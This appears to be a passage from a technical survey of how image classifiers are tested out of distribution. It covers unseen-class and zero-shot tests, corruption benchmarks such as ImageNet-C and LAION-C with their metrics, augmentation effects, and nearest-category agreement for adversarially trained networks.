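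| ResNet-50 with DINO | 74.8 | 71.1 | 67.2 | 63.2 |
| DeiT-S (a transformer) | 79.6 | 69.0 | 63.4 | 59.1 |
| CLIP | 73.4 | 69.8 | 66.4 | 63.5 |

Accuracy falls as categories become more distant from the training classes, but distant categories might be harder for any network to tell apart. To check, Sariyildiz and colleagues fine-tuned a whole ResNet-50 on each level of distance. The frozen features fell further behind the fine-tuned network as distance increased, so at least part of the decline comes from the features.

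These results support Gerritz and colleagues over a wider range of accuracies. CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another and mixes their labels, raised ResNet-50's accuracy on known classes by 2.5 points and lowered it by 3.1 points on level 1. DINO, which trains without labels by making features agree across altered versions of an image, had the opposite effect. The transformer's 3.8-point lead over ResNet-50 shrank to 0.1 points by level 3. Accuracy on known classes is still relevant, since a larger transformer, DeiT-B-distilled, had the highest accuracy on both the known classes (84.2%) and level 1 (73.7%).

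Adversarially robust training, which keeps the prediction constant within a small distance of each training image, made little difference. It lowered ResNet-50's score by 1.5 points on the known classes and by 0.5 points on both level 1 and level 3.

The number of labels can change which network scores higher. With one labelled image per category on level 1, the ordinary ResNet-50 reached 25.9% and the DINO version 19.8%. DINO began to score higher somewhere between 32 and 64 images per category. Anyone claiming that one network's features "separate unseen classes better" therefore needs to specify how many labels the probe had.

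### Naming a class without pictures of it

With clustering or a probe, a network can't name an unseen class unless someone supplies labels. Zero-shot learning lets the network name the class from a description instead, such as a list of attributes ("has stripes") or text. Gerritz and colleagues also call their own test "zero-shot", although it involves no description and produces no names.

*Zero-Shot Learning Through Cross-Modal Transfer* (Socher, Ganjoo and colleagues, 2013) is an early example. They represented each class name by a word vector, a list of 50 numbers learned from Wikipedia text so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. Using eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, they learned a linear map from image features to the word vectors of the class names. The system could then map a picture from one of the two withheld classes to a word vector and compare it with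 the vectors for the withheld names.

The method worked well when cats and trucks were withheld, because the map had learned from dogs and cars roughly where to place such images. It worked poorly when cats and dogs were withheld, because no remaining class was similar enough. The image features may still have separated cats from dogs while the map placed both groups in the wrong part of the word space, so the failure doesn't show that the features mixed them up.

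Zero-shot tests are much easier when the system knows that every image comes from an unseen class. Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*, tested a method called ALE on Animals with Attributes, a dataset of 50 animals described by 85 attributes. ALE named 59.9% of the unseen-class images correctly when it chose among only the ten unseen animals. When it could also choose known animals, its accuracy on the same classes fell to 16.8%. It gave most of the images known labels, much as the foxes and wolves were labeled "dog".

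A recent method adds unseen classes directly to a trained classifier. The last layer has a weight vector for each class, and multiplying it by the image's features gives the logit. Heyden, Ullah and colleagues (2026), in *CAST*, predict the weight vector for a new class from its description, which CLIP's text encoder turns into a list of numbers. If the columns of $Z$ hold these text vectors for the known classes and the columns of $W$ hold their weight vectors, the map from text to weights is

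$$\hat{P} = W Z^\top (Z Z^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

where $\lambda$ limits how strongly the map relies on directions that few known classes share. To add "penguin", the system multiplies $\hat{P}$ by the text vector for penguins.

The map sends to zero any part of a new description that is not a combination of the known descriptions. Heyden and colleagues measure the size of this part and find that accuracy on unseen classes is lower when the part is larger, across four datasets. This measure describes more precisely the difficulty Socher and colleagues had with cats and dogs. The bias towards known classes also remains. To counter it, CAST applies softmax to the known and new classes separately and answers from whichever group has the higher confidence.

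### "Unseen" classes in the pretraining data

Xian and colleagues found a serious flaw in the standard zero-shot tests. Most methods took their image features from a network pre-trained on ImageNet, which already contained some of the "unseen" classes. ImageNet included six of the ten test animals in Animals with Attributes, among them the leopard and the giant panda. It also included seven of the 12 test classes in aPY, a smaller dataset of everyday objects and animals, but only one of the 50 test classes in a dataset of birds.

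They made new splits without such overlap and retested 13 methods. On Animals with Attributes, every method's accuracy fell, by 8.7 to 27.6 percentage points. SAE fell the most, from 80.6%, the best result on the old split, to 53.0% on the new one. *A Generative Model For Zero Shot Learning Using Conditional Variational Autoencoders* (2017) also reports lower accuracy on the new splits.

Pretraining may not explain the whole drop, because the new splits also test different classes, which could be harder. The results for aPY suggest that the choice of classes matters, since nine of the 13 methods did better on the new split even though more than half of the old test classes overlapped with ImageNet. Clean splits are needed however large the drop is, because a class with labelled pictures in the pretraining data does not count as unseen.

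Changing the pretraining data can create the same problem for other test classes. Places suited Vaze and colleagues' tests on birds, cars and aircraft, but it is the wrong choice when the test classes are scenes, because Places consists of scenes. Xian and colleagues attributed one method's unusually good result on a scene dataset to a network pretrained on Places. The method scored 62.8%, compared with 59.1% when it used ImageNet features.

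A network may have seen an object in training even if the object's class was not among the training classes. Sariyildiz and colleagues inspected images that their classifiers had labelled with very high confidence. In several cases, the unseen category had arguably appeared in the training images without its label. They judged this too rare to affect their findings much.

Models trained on images and text from the web usually have no class list to check. CLIP's training set was about 400 times the size of ImageNet, and Sariyildiz and colleagues say they cannot confidently claim that their categories were unseen for it. They describe every model's accuracy as falling from each level to the next, but CLIP's rose slightly between levels 3 and 4, from 63.5% to 64.0%. This may be because the levels measure distance from ImageNet's classes, which CLIP was not trained specifically to classify.

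"Unseen" can therefore mean that a class is missing from the classifier's labelled training set, from all the images used in pretraining, or, as in the tests of CLIP, only from the list of names. A picture of a tulip with the caption "a red tulip" is close to a labelled example, even if nobody put "tulip" on a list of classes. CAST can add the label "penguin" without pictures of penguins, but its text encoder learned from captioned pictures, quite possibly including some of penguins. To test a web-trained model on a strictly unseen class, an experimenter would need something that could not have been in its data, such as a product designed after the data was collected.

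## Testing on corrupted images

An experimenter can score a classifier on corrupted images of familiar classes by counting its correct answers. The usual benchmark is ImageNet-C, from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 types of corruption, at five severities each, to the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, which networks do not normally train on. This produced 75 corrupted copies of each image, or 3.75 million images in all.

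| Category | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Some corruptions also vary at random within a severity level, so every foggy image has its own fog pattern. CIFAR-10-C applies the same corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test images.

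Networks tested on ImageNet-C may train on any collection of undamaged images and on other distortions, such as uniform noise, but they should not train on the 15 test corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich want to measure how well a network copes with corruptions that are new to it, much as people cope with a new Instagram filter. They provide four extra corruptions, one per category, for developers to tune their methods on. But the rule excludes only the exact corruptions in the test, and uniform noise looks a lot like Gaussian noise, which is one of them.

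### Corruption error

Some corruptions are much harder than others. AlexNet, a network from 2012, gets 92% of images wrong under impulse noise and 57% under changed brightness. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a network's errors by AlexNet's. If $E_{s,c}$ is the network's error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

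The average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error (mCE). Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100% by definition. A second measure counts only the errors that the corruption adds:

$$\text{relative CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c} - E_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

The average of this over the 15 corruptions is the relative mCE. Here are some made-up error rates for one corruption.

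| | Clean | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| AlexNet | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

The network's five errors add up to 2.50 and AlexNet's to 3.92, so the corruption error is 64%. Subtracting each network's clean error at each severity leaves totals of 1.30 and 1.72, so the relative corruption error is 76%.

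Most of the improvement from 100% to 64% comes from better clean accuracy. If corruption raised the network's error by 34 points on average, as it does AlexNet's, the network's error would average 58%. Its corruption error would then be only 74%, even though its relative corruption error would be 100%.

Something similar happened with real networks.

| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE (%) | Relative mCE (%) |
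|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

mCE fell by 23 points from AlexNet to ResNet-50, while relative mCE rose slightly. AlexNet's error averages about 79% over the 15 corruptions, 35 points above its error on clean images, and ResNet-50's averages about 61%, 37 points above its own clean error. ResNet-50 makes fewer mistakes on corrupted images mainly because it is more accurate overall. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed between the two.

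That conclusion may slightly understate ResNet-50's robustness, because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. AlexNet's error starts at 43.5%, so corruption can add at most 56.5 points, whereas it can add up to 76.1 points to ResNet-50's. If a corruption reduced both networks' accuracy to zero, ResNet-50 would have a relative error of 135%, even though both had failed equally. AlexNet is wrong about 90% of the time under the three types of noise, so the ceiling probably affects the comparison there.

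Relative mCE also weights mild corruptions heavily. JPEG compression adds only 17 points to AlexNet's error, so a few extra mistakes on JPEG images change the ratio considerably. SqueezeNet, a compact network, has a relative error of 229% on JPEG compression. Without that corruption, its relative mCE would be about 110% instead of 118%.

Later networks improved on both measures. DenseNet-121 has a higher clean error than ResNet-50 but a lower mCE, so clean accuracy can't explain its advantage. It may classify unfamiliar images better in general, or only those with the kinds of corruption in ImageNet-C.

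### Augmentations that resemble the test corruptions

Developers often try to improve corruption scores by randomly altering the training images (data augmentation). *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still describes augmentation as a dominant approach. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) asked how much of the benefit comes from augmentations that happen to look like the test corruptions.

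In the first experiment, CIFAR-10 networks were trained with various augmentations, none of which was motion blur, and then tested on motion-blurred images. Geometric changes, such as shifting the image sideways, still helped a great deal, while colour changes did not help at all. The training procedure overlays several altered copies of each picture, and when the copies are slightly shifted, the result looks much like a blurred picture.

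To measure such resemblance, Mintun and colleagues represent each alteration $t$ by the average change it causes in a network's features, $f(t)$. The distance from an augmentation scheme to a corruption is then

$$d = \min_{a} \left\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)] \right\rVert$$

where $a$ ranges over a large sample of the alterations that the scheme produces and $\mathbb{E}_c$ averages over random versions of the corruption. The formula uses the closest alteration rather than the average one because a network can learn from rare examples. In one experiment, the training images contained a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur. Error on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the mixture was almost zero.

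They computed this distance for 512 augmentation schemes, one for each possible combination of nine basic alterations. Schemes that came closer to a corruption usually led to fewer errors on it, and the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C.

If resemblance explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions and kept the ten farthest from ImageNet-C in their feature space. They called the new set ImageNet-C-bar and chose its severities so that a ResNet-50 with ordinary training would make about as many errors on it as on ImageNet-C. The table gives error rates for ResNet-50 in per cent.

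| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, cut the error by 8.8 points on ImageNet-C but by only 1.1 on the new set. AugMix, which blends several common alterations, kept about 60% of its gain on the new set. Five models whose robustness comes mainly from other sources, such as more training data or a different architecture, showed no consistent increase in error, so the new set isn't simply harder for every robust model.

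Resemblance doesn't explain everything, because training on images repainted in the style of artworks also helped less on the new set, even though such images don't look like any of the corruptions. The distance measure also gave at least one doubtful result. It rated a corruption called blue noise sample as unlike ImageNet-C, but Mintun and colleagues point out that it is conceptually similar to impulse noise, and every augmentation helped with it. Without this corruption and a checkerboard pattern, Patch Gaussian's error would be 57.2%, practically the same as the 57.4% for ordinary training.

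If the developer used augmentation, a low error on ImageNet-C is weak evidence of general robustness unless the error is also low on corruptions that look different from those in ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues compare the augmentations to a training set and the corruptions to a test set, which means ImageNet-C has only 15 test examples. The four extra corruptions that come with it add little as a separate check because they resemble the original 15.

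Preparing a network for one corruption can make it worse at others. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) notes that training with Gaussian noise makes networks more robust to noise but less robust to fog and changes in contrast. When Hendrycks and Dietterich removed noise from images before classifying them, ResNet-50's mCE rose from 76.7% to 82.1%, probably because the filter slightly blurred images that had no noise.

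### Training on every corruption except one

Mu and Gilmer (2019), in *MNIST-C*, tested whether training on many different corruptions prepares a network for any new one. They assembled 31 corruptions of handwritten digit images, 15 of which became the MNIST-C benchmark. For each of the 31, they fine-tuned a small network on the other 30 and tested it on the one left out.

Fine-tuning the network on 30 of the 31 corruptions raised its average accuracy on the one left out only from 90.4% to 91.7%. Fine-tuning on all 31 raised it to 98.0%, so the network could learn to handle the corruptions when it trained on them.

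The average gain was small, but accuracy on some corruptions changed substantially. Accuracy on shifted digits rose from 56% to 87%, presumably because some of the other 30 corruptions also move parts of the digit. Accuracy fell on six of the 15 corruptions in the benchmark, including from 91% to 75% on digits with an inverted stripe and from 96% to 85% on rescaled digits. What a network learns from other corruptions can therefore raise or lower its accuracy on a new one.

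Adversarially robust training had an even less predictable effect. Mu and Gilmer note that it greatly improves results on CIFAR-10-C, but on MNIST-C three networks trained this way made 2.1 to 2.4 times as many errors as an ordinary network. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so a network can resist small changes by rounding every pixel at the midpoint. Brightening an image enough pushes dark pixels past that midpoint, which is probably why one of the three networks got only 10% of brightened digits right, no better than chance, while the ordinary network got 97%.

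### Adapting to a corruption without labels

Some errors on corrupted images come from batch normalisation, which many networks use to rescale each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. At test time the network normally uses the mean and standard deviation from its training images, even when the test images are corrupted.

Suppose a feature has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean images, and takes the value 4 on one photograph. Batch normalisation turns this into 2, a strong signal. If fog halves every value of the feature, the photograph's value falls to 2, and normalising with the clean-image statistics gives 0. The mean over foggy images is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so normalising with these instead would restore the signal to 2.

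Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, made this correction using unlabelled corrupted images. They left the network's weights alone and only replaced the statistics. With few images available, they mixed the new mean $\mu_t$ with the training mean $\mu_s$:

$$\bar{\mu} = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_s + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_t$$

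where $n$ is the number of corrupted images and $N$ sets how much weight the training statistics keep. They treated the variance in the same way. Adapting to a single image lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7% to 71.4%, and adapting to eight lowered it to 65.0%. With all 50,000 images of the same corruption and severity, it reached 62.2%, the same as the much larger ResNeXt-101 without adaptation. Average accuracy on corrupted images rose from 39.2% to 50.7%.

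ResNet-50 had therefore learned features good enough to recognise many more corrupted images than its ordinary score suggests. But the adapted score measures something different from the ordinary score, because the network has used images from the test distribution. Schneider and colleagues consider this adaptation realistic for a car driving through a long sandstorm or a factory camera with dust on its lens. It is less realistic for a website that receives photographs from thousands of different cameras, where consecutive images rarely have the same corruption.

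Their work also supports measuring how far a corruption moves an image. The more a corruption changed the feature statistics, the more errors the network tended to make, and this relation was particularly close within a single category, such as blur. Even so, predictions of accuracy on one corruption based on another in the same category were typically wrong by 5 to 15 points.

Adaptation barely changed the scores of networks pre-trained on far more images. A ResNeXt-101 pre-trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images had an mCE of 51.7% without adaptation and 51.6% with it, and a larger version scored slightly worse with adaptation. One possible reason is that the Instagram images include many blurred, noisy and filtered ones.

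### How closely corrupted accuracy follows clean accuracy

In ImageNet-C's early results, networks with similar clean accuracy usually had similar corruption errors. To examine this relation, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, plotted accuracy on clean images against accuracy on corrupted ones for hundreds of CIFAR-10 classifiers, from modern networks to older methods such as nearest neighbours.

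Before fitting a line, they applied the probit transform $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, to both accuracies. It turns 50%, 84% and 97.7% into 0, 1 and 2, so the same gain in accuracy counts for more near 100%. This partly corrects the ceiling problem that affects relative mCE.

A straight line relating clean accuracy to accuracy on corrupted images accounted for 99% of the variation between classifiers for fog and 94% for brightness. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data mostly moved it along the line. Testing a classifier on foggy images therefore adds little to what is known from its clean accuracy, unless the classifier is well off the line. For Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction of pixel space, the line accounted for only 44%.

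Miller and colleagues suggest an explanation based on a simple model. Suppose that two classes form two round clouds of points. A corruption multiplies the distance between their centres by $\alpha$ and the spread of each cloud by $\gamma$, and also moves the centres in a random direction. For a linear classifier in many dimensions,

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{corrupted accuracy}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\, \Phi^{-1}(\text{clean accuracy})$$

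If $\alpha/\gamma$ is 0.5, a clean accuracy of 97.7% falls to 84%, and one of 84% falls to 69%. Every linear classifier follows the same line because its accuracy depends on the ratio of the distance between the centres to the spread, both measured along the direction it uses. The corruption reduces that ratio by the same factor in every direction, except for the effect of the random movement, which becomes small as the number of dimensions grows.

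Real images vary a lot in some directions, such as overall brightness, and very little in others, such as the differences between neighbouring pixels. Noise of equal strength in every direction obscures the small variations first. Two classifiers with the same clean accuracy can therefore lose different amounts of accuracy, depending on which directions they rely on. To check this, Miller and colleagues replaced the noise with noise that varies in the same directions as CIFAR-10 images. The line relating clean accuracy to noisy accuracy then accounted for 93% of the variation between classifiers, instead of 44%.

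The formula also assumes that the classifier contains no information about the random shift. Training on other data that resembles the corruption can break this assumption and put a classifier above the line. Augmentation should have the same effect, which would explain why augmented networks beat ordinary ones of similar clean accuracy on ImageNet-C.

Distance above the line is therefore better evidence of robustness than the raw score, but it may show only that the training data resembled the test. Differences that matter in practice can also exist with a value of 99%. The classifiers ranged from very weak to very strong, and a line can fit such a range closely even when two good networks differ by several points.

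### LAION-C and corruptions in web data

The problem of resemblance is worse for models trained on images from the web. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) reports a search of LAION-400M, which contains hundreds of millions of captioned web images, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions. The search easily found similar images. Training a model on LAION-400M therefore unintentionally breaks the spirit of the rule against training on the test corruptions. The paper argues that ImageNet-C is no longer out of distribution for such models, and that their high scores may show only that their training data included blurred and noisy images.

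They designed six new corruptions, which they call distortions, to be rare even on the web:

| Corruption | What it does to the photograph |
|---|---|
| Mosaic | replaces each tile with another picture of similar average colour |
| Glitched | shifts random regions sideways and separates the colour channels |
| Vertical lines | redraws the photograph as short, bent vertical strokes |
| Geometric shapes | covers it with up to 1,000 squares, circles and stars |
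| Stickers | covers it with up to 1,200 small patches from other photographs |
| Luminance checkerboard | makes alternate squares of a grid lighter and darker |

Li, Klein and colleagues merged 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as "dog", "boat" and "tool", to allow a comparison with people. Random guessing therefore gives 6.25% accuracy. They used 273 photographs per broad class and applied each corruption at five severities, which produced 131,040 images. They tested 58 vision models.

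LAION-C separated these models much more clearly than ImageNet-C did, but the two benchmarks ranked them fairly similarly. Among 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.66, so the benchmarks put about 83% of model pairs in the same order. ImageNet-C scores therefore still give some information about how models perform on new corruptions, although both rankings may partly reflect accuracy on clean images.

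The scores also suggest that robustness to different corruptions can take different abilities. Stickers and geometric shapes both cover parts of the object, but a large BEiT model got 44% of images with stickers right and only 12% of those with shapes. A large vision transformer pre-trained with CLIP got 22% right with stickers and 55% with shapes.

### Is a harder test more out of distribution?

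Li, Klein and colleagues use low accuracy as one sign that LAION-C is further from the training data than ImageNet-C. They reason that if the same models do much worse on one dataset than on another, the first is probably more out of distribution. But they chose the corruptions partly because they were hard for models, and they adjusted the highest severity until either people or a standard vision transformer performed at chance. Low accuracy at that severity was therefore part of the design, so counting it as evidence that the images are unfamiliar would be circular.

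Images can also be hard to classify for reasons unrelated to the training data. At the highest severity, stickers cover about 92% of the object. Any classifier might fail on such an image, or on a severely blurred photograph, however many examples it had trained on.

The researchers partly answered this objection by fine-tuning a large vision transformer, pre-trained on LAION, on more than 336,000 other ImageNet photographs with the same six corruptions. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 81% on mosaics, from 51% to 94% on vertical lines and from 25% to 67% on stickers. Most of the images must therefore still contain enough information for a classifier to recognise them, although the strongest mosaics and stickers may not.

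The fine-tuning experiment is arguably better evidence of unfamiliarity than the low scores are, because fine-tuning on the corruptions removed so many of the errors. It would be more convincing if the same experiment were also run on ImageNet-C corruptions for which the models start with similar accuracy. Fine-tuning should help less if those corruptions are already familiar to web-trained models.

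The remaining evidence doesn't involve accuracy. The Fréchet distance compares two collections of images through the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of their features, which here came from a CLIP model:

$$\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

The distance was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. This measure avoids the circularity, but it compares whole collections. Mosaics could be far from the average web image even if LAION contained thousands of them. Mintun and colleagues found that a small share of similar training images was enough to keep error low, and that distances between averages predicted error poorly. The distance from each test image to its closest training images would be more relevant.

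Some such images probably exist in LAION. The code for the glitched images draws on a public program for making glitch art, and people have long put photo mosaics online. LAION-C's distortions are very likely rarer in web-scraped training data than ImageNet-C's, but it would be too strong to call them absent. The most direct test would be to remove similar images from the training data, retrain the model and measure how far its accuracy on LAION-C falls.

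### Comparing models with people

For the human baseline, 19 students classified LAION-C images in 11,400 laboratory trials. Each image appeared for 2.5 seconds, and the student then had two seconds to click one of 16 icons. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five severities. EVA-G and EVA02-L are large vision transformers trained partly to fill in hidden parts of images.

| | Mosaic | Glitched | Lines | Shapes | Stickers | Checkerboard | Average |
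|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 50.8 | 71.0 | 43.6 | 34.3 | 29.1 | 53.1 | 47.0 |
| Best person | 58.0 | 78.7 | 55.3 | 40.4 | 35.7 | 63.4 | 55.2 |
| EVA-G | 48.8 | 70.8 | 53.6 | 81.0 | 53.4 | 97.2 | 67.5 |
| EVA02-L | 53.6 | 78.2 | 58.2 | 76.4 | 40.6 | 93.6 | 66.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 28.0 | 20.8 | 18.8 | 21.2 | 7.0 | 23.4 | 19.9 |
| GPT-4o | 42.8 | 65.1 | 45.4 | 54.2 | 36.5 | 80.1 | 54.1 |
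| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34.9 | 46.2 | 37.0 | 60.9 | 38.1 | 84.4 | 50.2 |

Li, Klein and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or beat the best human observers, though people were far ahead a few years earlier. On mosaics, glitched images and vertical lines, the best people and the best models score within about five points of each other, and people still beat every model on the strongest vertical lines. The models' large lead comes from the other three corruptions.

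Taking the best result for each corruption favours the models, since there were 58 of them and each student appears to have seen only two of the six corruptions, which leaves about six people per corruption. The conclusion still holds, because EVA-G alone averages 67.5%, compared with 55.2% for a composite of the best person on each corruption.

It is less clear whether the models are better at recognising damaged objects. Li, Klein and colleagues suspect that when stickers hide nearly the whole object, some models infer the answer from the strips of background still visible, such as water around a boat. That would give the right label but fail for a boat on a trailer. Models and people also tended to make mistakes on different images. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means errors on exactly the same images, the models' agreement with people ranged from about 0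 to 0.45.

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which take both images and text, did about as well as the students but worse than the EVA models. When GPT-4o misclassified an image with stickers, it typically named something shown on one of the stickers. Both models date from 2024, and their developers have since released much stronger ones, so these scores are a poor guide to current multimodal models.

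## One measure for both: agreement with the nearest training image

Tests on unseen classes usually produce an AUROC, and tests on corrupted images an accuracy or an mCE. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2023), in *Probing Predictions on OOD Images via Nearest Categories*, proposed a measure that works the same way for both. For each test image they find the closest image in the training set, then check whether the classifier gives the test image the same label as that neighbour. The share of test images for which it does is the nearest category generalisation (NCG) accuracy:

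$$\text{NCG} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i) = y_{\text{nn}}(x_i)\right]$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the classifier's label for test image $x_i$, and $y_{\text{nn}}(x_i)$ is the label of its nearest training image. The formula doesn't use a correct label for the test image, so it also works when there is none.

Suppose a network trains on the handwritten digits 0 to 8 and then sees a 9. The training image closest to this 9 is a 4 with a nearly closed top. The answer "4" counts as a success and "7" as a failure. Here are made-up results for five 9s.

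| Picture of a 9 | Nearest training image | Network's label | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | yes |
| B | 4 | 7 | no |
| C | 7 | 7 | yes |
| D | 7 | 4 | no |
| E | 4 | 4 | yes |

The NCG accuracy is 0.6. "Accuracy" is slightly misleading, since "4" is no more correct for a 9 than "7" is. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training image, has an NCG accuracy of 1 on any set of images, but it classifies photographs poorly. We can therefore learn something about how a network extrapolates from its NCG accuracy, though a higher value doesn't make the network better.

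### What counts as nearest

Yang and colleagues measured the distance between images in pixel space and in feature space. Pixel distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between two images' pixel values, which here run from 0 to 1. Feature distance uses the same formula, but with a trained network's features for the two images instead of their pixel values.

Pixel distance often disagrees with human judgement. If a black image contains a white vertical stroke one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall, moving the stroke one column to the right changes 40 pixels by 1 each, a distance of $\sqrt{40}$, or about 6.3. Erasing the stroke changes only 20 pixels, a distance of about 4.5. By this measure, the original is closer to a blank image than to a copy of itself shifted by one pixel. The nearest training image to a photograph of a fox may be a ship on a background of the same colour,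 and a network that answers "dog" would then count as failing.

Feature distance is usually closer than pixel distance to what people mean by similarity, but it makes agreement less informative. Two images with nearly the same features will usually get the same label, so some agreement is almost guaranteed if the features come from the classifier being tested, or from one trained on the same classes. Agreement in pixel space is more surprising, because ordinary training doesn't explicitly require a network to give the same label to images that are close in pixel distance.

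### Training a network to resist small changes

The study grew out of an interest in adversarially robust networks. An ordinary network can change its answer when someone alters an image by an amount too small to see, provided they choose the alteration to fool that network. Such an altered image is an adversarial example. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, described training against such examples as a problem with two nested parts:

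$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

For an image $x$ with label $y$, the inner part searches an allowed set $S$ for the change $\delta$ that gives the largest loss $L$ (the number that training is meant to reduce). The outer part adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to lower that largest loss.

Nobody can solve the inner part exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent. The algorithm calculates which small change to the pixels would increase the loss fastest and takes a step in that direction. If the step takes the image outside the allowed set, the algorithm moves it back to the nearest allowed point, then repeats the process. Training then updates the weights using the final altered image.

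Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proposed a variant called TRADES. Its loss has separate terms for accuracy and for robustness:

$$\min_{f} \; \mathbb{E} \left[ L(f(x), y) + \beta \max_{\lVert x' - x \rVert \le r} L(f(x), f(x')) \right]$$

In this formula, $f(x)$ is the network's full set of softmax outputs. The first term compares these outputs with the true label. The second compares them with the outputs for the image $x'$ within a radius $r$ that changes them most, and $\beta$ weights this term. The second term doesn't involve the true label, so a network can keep it low by being consistently wrong. In one of Zhang and colleagues' toy examples, a classifier that always gives the same answer is perfectly robust but wrong half the time.

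The trade-off is substantial in practice. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and measured accuracy on clean images and on images altered by an attack. Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7% and raised accuracy under attack from 26.5% to 50.6%.

Yang and colleagues used both methods and measured radii by pixel distance. A radius of 2 on a CIFAR-10 image allows every colour value to change by about 9 levels out of 255, which is hard to see. Within that radius of a training image, a perfectly robust network would give every image the training image's label, as a nearest-neighbour classifier normally would. It isn't obvious what the network should do further away, where neither term of the TRADES loss applies.

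### Agreement on unseen classes

The unseen-class test left a class out of training and measured NCG accuracy on its images. On CIFAR-10, the average in pixel space was 0.24 for ordinary networks and 0.34 for networks trained with TRADES at radius 2. On ImgNet100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, it was 0.04 for both.

A classifier that picked uniformly at random from $C$ labels would agree with the neighbour $1/C$ of the time, which is 0.11 for CIFAR-10 with one class missing and about 0.01 for ImgNet100. All four averages are well above this level but also far below 1. Yang and colleagues conclude that robust networks "resemble a nearest neighbor classifier" on OOD data, but this is true only in comparison with ordinary networks. On CIFAR-10, the robust networks still disagreed with the nearest neighbour on about two thirds of images from unseen classes.

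Rounding may partly explain the equality on ImgNet100. Two averages that both round to 0.04 could be as far apart as 0.035 and 0.045, so the robust networks could have scored up to 29% higher, or somewhat lower. The radius may also matter, because developers usually resize ImageNet photographs to 224 by 224 pixels, and at that size a radius of 2 allows every colour value to change by only 1.3 levels.

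On MNIST, the result depended on which digit was missing from training. This makes sense, because when the missing digit has one close lookalike, as 9 does, there is an obvious label for the network and the nearest training image to agree on. There may be no such label for other digits.

Dependence on lookalikes also makes $1/C$ too low a standard for chance. If the network gives label $k$ to a share $p_k$ of the images, and a share $q_k$ of the nearest neighbours have that label, then matching them up at random gives an expected agreement of

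$$\sum_{k} p_k \, q_k$$

In the example with five 9s, the network and the neighbours each label 60% of the pictures "4" and 40% "7". If their labels were matched at random, the expected agreement would be $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52$. The NCG accuracy of 0.6 is well above $1/9$ but only slightly above 0.52.

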